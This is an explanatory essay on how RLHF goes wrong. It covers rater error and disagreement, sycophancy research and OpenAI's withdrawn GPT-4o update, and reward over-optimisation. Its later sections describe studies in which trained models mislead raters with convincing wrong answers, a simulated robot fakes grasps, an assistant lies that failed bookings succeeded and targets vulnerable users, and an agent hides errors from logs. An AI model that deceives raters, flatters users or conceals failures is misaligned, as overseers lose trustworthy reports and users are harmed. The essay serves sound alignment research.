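A reward model pools raters' choices on similar items, so fitting one works a bit like holding a vote, even when each item gets only one rating. If random slips turn a unanimous preference into a 70–30 split, the model still learns which kind of answer is better, though it needs more data and predicts a smaller difference in reward. If raters tend to favor the same kind of bad answer, the model learns to give such answers higher scores.

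If a hundred copies of the simulated rater that reversed 10% of its choices voted on each comparison, the majority vote would correct those errors. But Lee and colleagues also simulated a rater that gave more weight to the end of each clip, as a forgetful viewer might. A majority vote of a hundred copies of this rater would still tend to favour clips that end well over clips that are better as a whole.

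### What agreement figures can show

If all the disagreement among the InstructGPT contractors came from independent mistakes, an error rate of 16% per rater would explain it. Two such raters would both be right about 70% of the time and both wrong about 3% of the time, so they would agree about 73% of the time. A majority vote of five such raters would then be wrong on about 3% of comparisons.

But the same 73% could come from raters who make no careless mistakes and simply have different tastes. The figure also doesn't show how many mistakes raters share. In the extreme case where 30% of items mislead every rater, they agree on every item and are wrong on 30% of them. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected its raters partly for their agreement with researchers' judgements. That probably raised agreement, but it would also favour raters who share the researchers' blind spots.

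Agreement between raters also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check language model outputs for ten kinds of error, and collected five extra sets of ratings for 200 pairs of outputs. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a score that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. It was 0.94 for whether the model had refused a reasonable request, which is easy to spot, and 0.64 for whether it had made a factual error, which takes work to check.

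To catch inattentive raters, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it affect their other ratings, an error that attention checks don't catch.

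Careless ratings are a simpler problem, at least when raters make different mistakes, because collecting more ratings averages the mistakes out. Casper and colleagues note that paying per item rewards haste, and that people who do this kind of work increasingly hand it to chatbots. The chatbots may be the bigger worry, because raters who consult the same one will tend to make the same mistakes. More ratings wouldn't average those out, even as measured agreement rose. A malicious rater could also plant a fault in the model, for example by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are.

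### Long and confident answers

Hosking and colleagues also looked at which errors raters punish. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, while a separate group marked the errors in them. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore learn to penalize refusals more than false claims. When raters checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely, which suggests that raters give errors too little weight partly because of how developers ask for scores.

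Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves. On its own this is weak evidence of bias, because a longer answer may be more useful.

The evidence on confidence is much better, because the researchers deliberately varied how confident the models sounded. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer in styles such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers then checked the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table excludes refusals. Its last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. This rate is a minimum calculated from the other two columns, assuming that the sample was typical and that every answer the crowdworkers marked as wrong really was wrong.

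| Style of answer | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by researchers | Lowest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

As the answers became more confident, the crowdworkers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers' percentages are rough, because the 300 answers were divided among five styles, with about 60 in each. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But a gap between 2% and 25% is too large to be explained by a small sample. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

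These raters had help that many raters lack. Their instructions were to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers combined several ratings of each output, mostly by taking the most common verdict. Most of the errors still went undetected after the ratings were combined.

Answers that sounded more confident also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, because good answers may sound more confident.

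### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with users who are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features.

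The model predicted about 71% of choices correctly, roughly as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

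Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people prefer a correction to persuasive agreement. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user, with reasons, and one that persuasively agreed. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The raters had no stake in the misconception, so flattery can't explain their mistakes, and they seem to have found the wrong answer convincing.

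On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the truthful one 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was a correction without reasons, the model scored the sycophantic answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. Both figures are based on the predicted rating *P*, not the human rating *H*.

More recent work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this research might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used an AI judge to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted that agreement. Their main measure is how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

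| Dataset | Who did the rating | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they were the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserve it, though a reward model could still learn from those cases to favor agreement in general. The worrying figure is the 23.4% from Chatbot Arena, where people tended to choose the answer that endorsed a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the answer that didn't.

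The datasets differ in their prompts, mix of claims and raters, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But it does suggest that people who do the same rating task share this bias, and that people in general don't. If so, developers could reduce it by changing who they ask and what they ask them, but not by adding more raters of the same kind.

In these datasets, the rater was often not the person seeking help. People rating advice about their own lives appear to be easier to please. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair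 the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, the sycophantic model's answers scored 9% higher for quality, and participants were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

These ratings are harder to call mistaken than factual errors are, because some of the 800 may well have been in the right. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person in a dispute whom an online community had already judged to be in the wrong. They too preferred the answers that took their side.

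People may prefer agreeable answers only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. One was the model's ordinary behaviour, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In two randomised studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 got feedback from one of them on emails they had written. Users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one, and the quality of their final emails was about the same with all four.

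Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a modest preference for extra flattery could have gone unnoticed. Taken at face value, the results suggest that training on user ratings would make a blunt model about as agreeable as the ordinary version, but mostly not more so. That is less alarming than a steady increase in flattery, but the ordinary version already gave in on many questions.

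### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version's replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

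OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. According to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The posts don't give the signals' weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs data.

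The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

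The episode looks like a shared error on a very large scale. The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both measured whether users liked the answers. If users lean towards agreeable answers, both are biased in the same direction, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. There were few expert testers, but they applied a different standard. Their job was to judge whether the model followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on intended behaviour, which discourages sycophancy.

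OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, block launches over problems with personality or honesty even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try new versions before release.

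In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would help if people grew tired of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do, at least within a few weeks. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. People normally prefer advice from friends and family to advice from an AI. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, largely because people felt understood. The effect was small, but it appeared early and lasted throughout the study.

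### When raters want different things

Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken. Suppose 60% of raters like blunt answers, 40% like gentle ones, and all of them know what they want. A standard reward model doesn't represent the two groups separately. It fits a single difference in reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of bluntness. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a *β* of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a blunt answer by exp(0.41 / 0.1), or about 58. The policy then gives blunt answers 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer gentle ones.

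Comparisons also don't record how much people care. If the majority barely minds either way and the minority finds bluntness distressing, the data look the same as if both groups cared equally.

With more than two answers, the result can depend on which ones the raters happen to see. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards put the answers in order of how many comparisons they win:

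| Answer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A | (55% + 55%) / 2 = 55% |
| B | (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5% |
| C | (45% + 0%) / 2 = 22.5% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. It ranks options by their total wins against all the others, which is an old voting rule called the Borda count. The rule has some merit here, since B is every rater's first or second choice while 45% of raters put A last. But without C in the data, the model would score A highest, so a developer who adds C changes the winner, probably without knowing it.

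The choice of raters matters for the same reason. A different set of equally careful raters might produce a different model. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34. They also cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause is unclear.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats disagreement as largely manageable. The article predicts that people will still disagree however much they reflect, and proposes that a system should notice when the answer to a question depends on that disagreement. The system could then do something every side considers reasonable, or leave the decision to people. Doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but not in an emergency such as a car's brakes failing while someone is driving.

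It is hard to tell rater error from disagreement with a single reward model, because a reward difference of 0.41 could mean that two groups disagree, or that everybody prefers the same answer but picks the wrong one 40% of the time. Developers would have to record who gave each rating and sometimes ask the same person the same question twice. Raters who made a mistake will often change their answer, while those who disagree with other raters will mostly repeat it.

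Another response is to tailor answers to the user. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and said it would let people choose among several. This is sensible for differences in taste, but it can make errors of fact worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A user who prefers gentle answers should probably get them, but a profile that reveals this preference may also reveal the user's beliefs.

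## How does a system in training come to fool its raters?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object, and the raters approved. OpenAI described the case in the post that announced the backflip, as an example of a system tricking its evaluators.

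The robot didn't need a plan to fool its raters. Early in training, the hand moves more or less at random. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 ends in a real grasp, and one in 50 ends with the hand merely in front of the object. If raters approve both, about 95% of the approved attempts are fakes. Training makes approved behaviour more likely, so it mostly reinforces the fake. The system gets the same reward either way, and the fake is probably easier to learn because it doesn't require closing the fingers around anything.

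The error here lies in the rating gap, *H* − *V*, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't have helped.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for raters to judge depth. The fix was simple, but it removed only this one ambiguity, and the researchers had to notice the problem first. OpenAI doesn't say how they noticed it. If they suspected it, they could easily have confirmed it, since a simulator stores the positions of the hand and the object. But they couldn't have detected it from the ratings alone, because approval rises in the same way when a robot really learns to grasp.

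### Over-optimisation

A system can also exploit the reward model, as happened in the Atari experiment where the reward model was frozen. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the predicted rating *P* keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure peaks and then falls.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed this with human raters. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model but varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raters compared the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted ratings went with worse summaries.

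A reward model can fail this way and still look good on ordinary data. When people edited summaries to improve them, the largest reward model in one test rated the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as human raters did (84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model rated it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A system in training can exploit this bias towards length on every answer, even though the bias hardly affects the reward model's average.

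Tracing the whole curve with human raters would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised against a smaller model and tracked the gold score.

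They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method, best-of-*n*, in which the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. The gold score followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* (*α* − *β* *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* (*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the system. The constant *α* sets how fast the score improves at first, and *β* sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. A score of 0 is the average for the starting model.

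For best-of-*n*, the distance depends only on *n*, with *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses invented constants, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The score peaks at about 150 answers. With about 24 million, it would fall back to 0, and the chosen answer would be no better than one picked at random, even though it would have the highest predicted rating of all. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

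Larger reward models and more data both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. The penalty for drifting, which InstructGPT also used, only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

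Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model learns to reward length, and it continues to do so for answers that are far too long. The bell-shaped random errors in the earlier example of Goodhart's law wouldn't explain the fall, because they would slow the improvement but never reverse it.

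Fresh ratings help with this, as they did in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers split the same distance into *k* rounds of reinforcement learning and trained a new reward model for each round. Under some simplifying assumptions, the final score rises by *β* *d* ln *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the "true" score was a model's output. The gold model stands in for the raters, so the curves show the prediction gap, *P* − *H*, but not whether the raters are right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the robot hand as an example of what their set-up leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall with human raters, however, so it isn't just an artefact of using a model as the judge.

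Doing without a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods too. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that developers can reduce the problem by using several reward models together, but this can't correct a mistake that all the models have learned from the same raters.

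### Fooling people as well as the reward model

In the summarisation experiment, raters could see that the over-optimised summaries were bad. It would be worse if optimisation produced wrong answers that raters liked. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so that they could measure *V* and *H* separately.

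One task was reading comprehension. A model got a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task was to write a program that solved a problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every one of the problem's unit tests (34 on average). The researchers used models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained them to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

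- For reading, a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model that had learned from the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users.
- For programming, a check of whether the program passed the two easiest unit tests. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, and a pilot study had found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

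People then judged the model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions for each task. The reading raters were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming raters were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

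Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the ratings a lot.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

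With the specific reward model, the raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

These figures also show roughly where the extra approvals went. Each extra wrong output that raters approve raises both the approval rate and the error rate. Each extra right output they approve raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate by the same amount. So if the share of right outputs stays the same, the rise in wrong approvals is half the sum of the changes in approval rate and error rate. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For reading with the specific reward model, it is about 11 points, which is more than the whole rise in approval, so the raters must also have approved fewer right answers than before.

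Wen and colleagues checked whether the result came from a few gullible raters or from raters making less effort. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the outputs from after reinforcement learning, so the result did not come from just a few of them. The raters did not make less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions with both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on programs from the trained model.

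The most informative check was a control in which the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead. On a subset of 160 questions, the models then became more accurate, and false positives rose much less. So the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have made wrong answers convincing.

The programming results show how a flawed reward can lead to wrong ratings. Training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. The models never saw the tests that raters would write, but those tests were simple too, and some wrong programs passed all of them. The programs had also become harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests.

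The misleading outputs were also hard to detect by other means. Researchers had previously built a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt. A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, could detect that code almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, it did little better than guessing.

### How far the result extends

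The raters had three minutes to judge answers about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. They can't have read most passages in full, so the experiment tests whether training can teach a system to get past a spot check. I think it is still relevant, because a lot of real rating is a spot check, and Wen and colleagues note that users who compare chatbots may spend only a minute on it. The time limit applied only to the test, and not to the people whose judgements trained the specific reward model, so it can't explain why training favoured persuasive wrong answers, though it may explain why so many got past the raters.

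The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF because the reward came from an automatic check, not human ratings. The check was still a fair imitation of a rater. Its results correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts and above the 0.49 correlation between true correctness and the raters' verdicts. The small number of programming raters bothers me more. With only 10 of them, the rise in error was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for reading).

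The models were also small, and newer ones could fool raters either more often or less often. A stronger model gets more answers right, which leaves fewer wrong ones to defend, but it can probably defend those better. A brief search found no direct replication on stronger models.

Later related evidence is mixed. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses that got the top rating to more than 80%, but four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. By contrast, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared public models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and found no evidence that preference training increased "faking", though faking is a different behaviour from the one Wen and colleagues measured.

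The evidence about the newest systems is mostly testimony. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. According to the essay, this happens mainly on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Training that rewards work for looking good would be expected to do the most damage on such tasks. But the essay describes one researcher's experience, so it can't establish how often the behaviour occurs or whether human ratings caused it.

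### Training on user feedback

Unlike users, paid raters have no personal stake in the answer. But developers also have reasons to train on users' reactions, which cost nothing, arrive continuously and reflect what customers like. OpenAI used them to train the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied what happens when a developer optimises hard for such reactions, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

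The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the assistant's booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the assistant admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a harmful habit and approved of replies that encouraged it, so the model learned to give such replies. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though they went against the model's safety training.

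Not all users would realistically reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice then earns 98% approval, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart can earn 100%, so it has a small incentive to target the minority, and it can do so without losing any approval from the majority.

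The model could tell the groups apart because the researchers had given it some background on each user. For the vulnerable group, this background implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result also held when they did not tell the model that these users were gullible. Paid raters are usually safer in this respect because a model normally has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

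Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm, with limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even at up to 75% of the training data. They also had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

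These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They argue that an experiment with real people would have been very costly and perhaps unethical. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. I think the experiments are good evidence that a model trained this way will learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if one exists and the model can recognise its members. The experiments don't show how many real users would reward such behaviour.

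Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to show which models had become harmful. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. The extra safety data made the harmful models harder to detect, because it improved their benchmark scores without removing the behaviour. Using a language model to inspect the trained model's conversations worked better than the benchmarks when the harm was obvious, but it could miss the subtler behaviour in the booking task. This inspection also needs conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has.

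## What follows when raters see only part of what a system did?

The simulated travel assistant learned to lie about bookings, and users didn't catch it because they couldn't see the error message from its booking tool. People who rate AI agents often can't see everything either, since much of an agent's work happens in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model has read. The paper works out mathematically what RLHF teaches a system when raters see only part of what it did.

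### What the rater sees and believes

In the model, the system sees everything that happens, but the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. The rater assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the observation. The rater then values the observation at the average value of these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

The true return of a trajectory *s* is the total reward of its steps, which is its intended value *V*(*s*). Suppose the rater sees only the observation *o*, and assigns probability *B*(*s*′ | *o*) to each trajectory *s*′ that might lie behind it. The return as it looks to the rater is then

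*H*(*s*) = sum over all *s*′ of *B*(*s*′ | *o*) × *V*(*s*′)

When raters compare two logs, they choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula, based on the difference in *H*. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always produce the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons recovers *H* up to a constant. The prediction gap then disappears, and whatever still goes wrong comes from the rating gap, *H* − *V*. They split this gap into two errors:

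overestimation error: *E*⁺ = max(0, *H* − *V*)

underestimation error: *E*⁻ = max(0, *V* − *H*)

At least one of *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ is always zero, so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ = *H* − *V*. For a policy, each quantity is the average over the trajectories the policy produces.

The model assumes that raters calculate expected values, which real people don't do. It also assumes that raters don't know how the current policy behaves. If they reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often it hid its failures, their errors would cancel out on average and RLHF would work as intended, even if they never looked at the logs.

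### How suspicious does a rater have to be?

The paper's main example is an agent that installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. An ordinary installation command records success or failure in the log. The agent can also discard error messages by adding a few characters to the command, so that the log still shows a successful installation but has no trace of a failed one.

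Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts a further *r*, which represents how much the rater dislikes concealment. The possible totals are 11 for success, −4 for an open failure, −4 − *r* for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the drivers.

If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Let *h* be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks as if it is worth

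(1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *h*(5 + *r*)

Hiding errors makes a difference only when the installation fails. An open failure gets −4, so logging errors gets the better rating only if −4 is greater than 1 − *h*(5 + *r*), which means

*h* > 5 / (5 + *r*)

With *r* = 1, the value in the paper's main experiments, the rater has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before rating it below a log that shows one. With *r* = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect either threshold. The rater has to be very suspicious or strongly dislike concealment to rate silence lower, because silence might mean that nothing went wrong, whereas an open failure is certainly bad.

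The table shows the average returns when *r* = 1, the installation has a 50% chance of success and the rater's suspicion *h* is 50%.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Return as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The policy that logs errors is best, but the rater prefers the one that hides them. The rater overestimates the second policy by 1.5 on average, the same figure Lang and colleagues report for this case. They trained a reward model on a simulated rater's choices and computed the best policy under that model, which hid errors. When they varied *h* and *r*, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

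### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return.

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better to the rater. In symbols, *E*⁺(π) > *E*⁺(π_ref) and *H*(π) > *H*(π_ref).
- A policy shows **overjustification** if its underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true return is also lower. In symbols, *E*⁻(π) < *E*⁻(π_ref) and *V*(π) < *V*(π_ref).

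Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less intuitive, because giving a rater more accurate information is normally good. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Describing the work for the full hour would give the adviser a more accurate picture but leave no time for planning.

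Under the paper's central theorem, deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways for RLHF to go wrong in this model, assuming that the same events always produce the same observations. If a policy π* has the highest possible true return but not the highest possible rating, and a policy π_obs has the highest possible rating but not the highest possible true return, then π_obs must show at least one of these two failures relative to π*.

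The proof is short. The policy π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so *H*(π_obs) − *H*(π*) and *V*(π*) − *V*(π_obs) are both positive. Since *H* − *V* equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, their sum can also be written as

[*E*⁺(π_obs) − *E*⁺(π*)] + [*E*⁻(π*) − *E*⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must therefore be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs has the higher overestimation error and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is, π_obs has the lower underestimation error and is worse, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues note that DPO has the same problems because it learns from the same comparisons.

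I read the theorem as a way of classifying failures. It doesn't predict how often they happen or how severe they are, which depends on what the rater sees and believes. The classes are also broader than their names suggest. Suppose a rater can't tell an excellent outcome worth 10 from a disaster worth −100, and thinks they are equally likely. The rater will then value the excellent outcome at −45. A system that could reliably produce it will learn to produce an unmistakably mediocre outcome worth 5 instead. This counts as overjustification, even though the system is avoiding good work that looks bad rather than reporting anything extra.

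### Why more suspicion isn't always the answer

A sufficiently suspicious rater stops the agent from hiding errors, but may teach it to waste effort on tasks that will probably fail. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of success. Trying it openly then has an average return of −2.5, so the agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. But to a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping seems to be worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Hiding errors seems to be worth −2.86, and trying openly seems to be worth its true value of −2.5. So the agent learns to attempt the installation just to show that it isn't concealing a failure.

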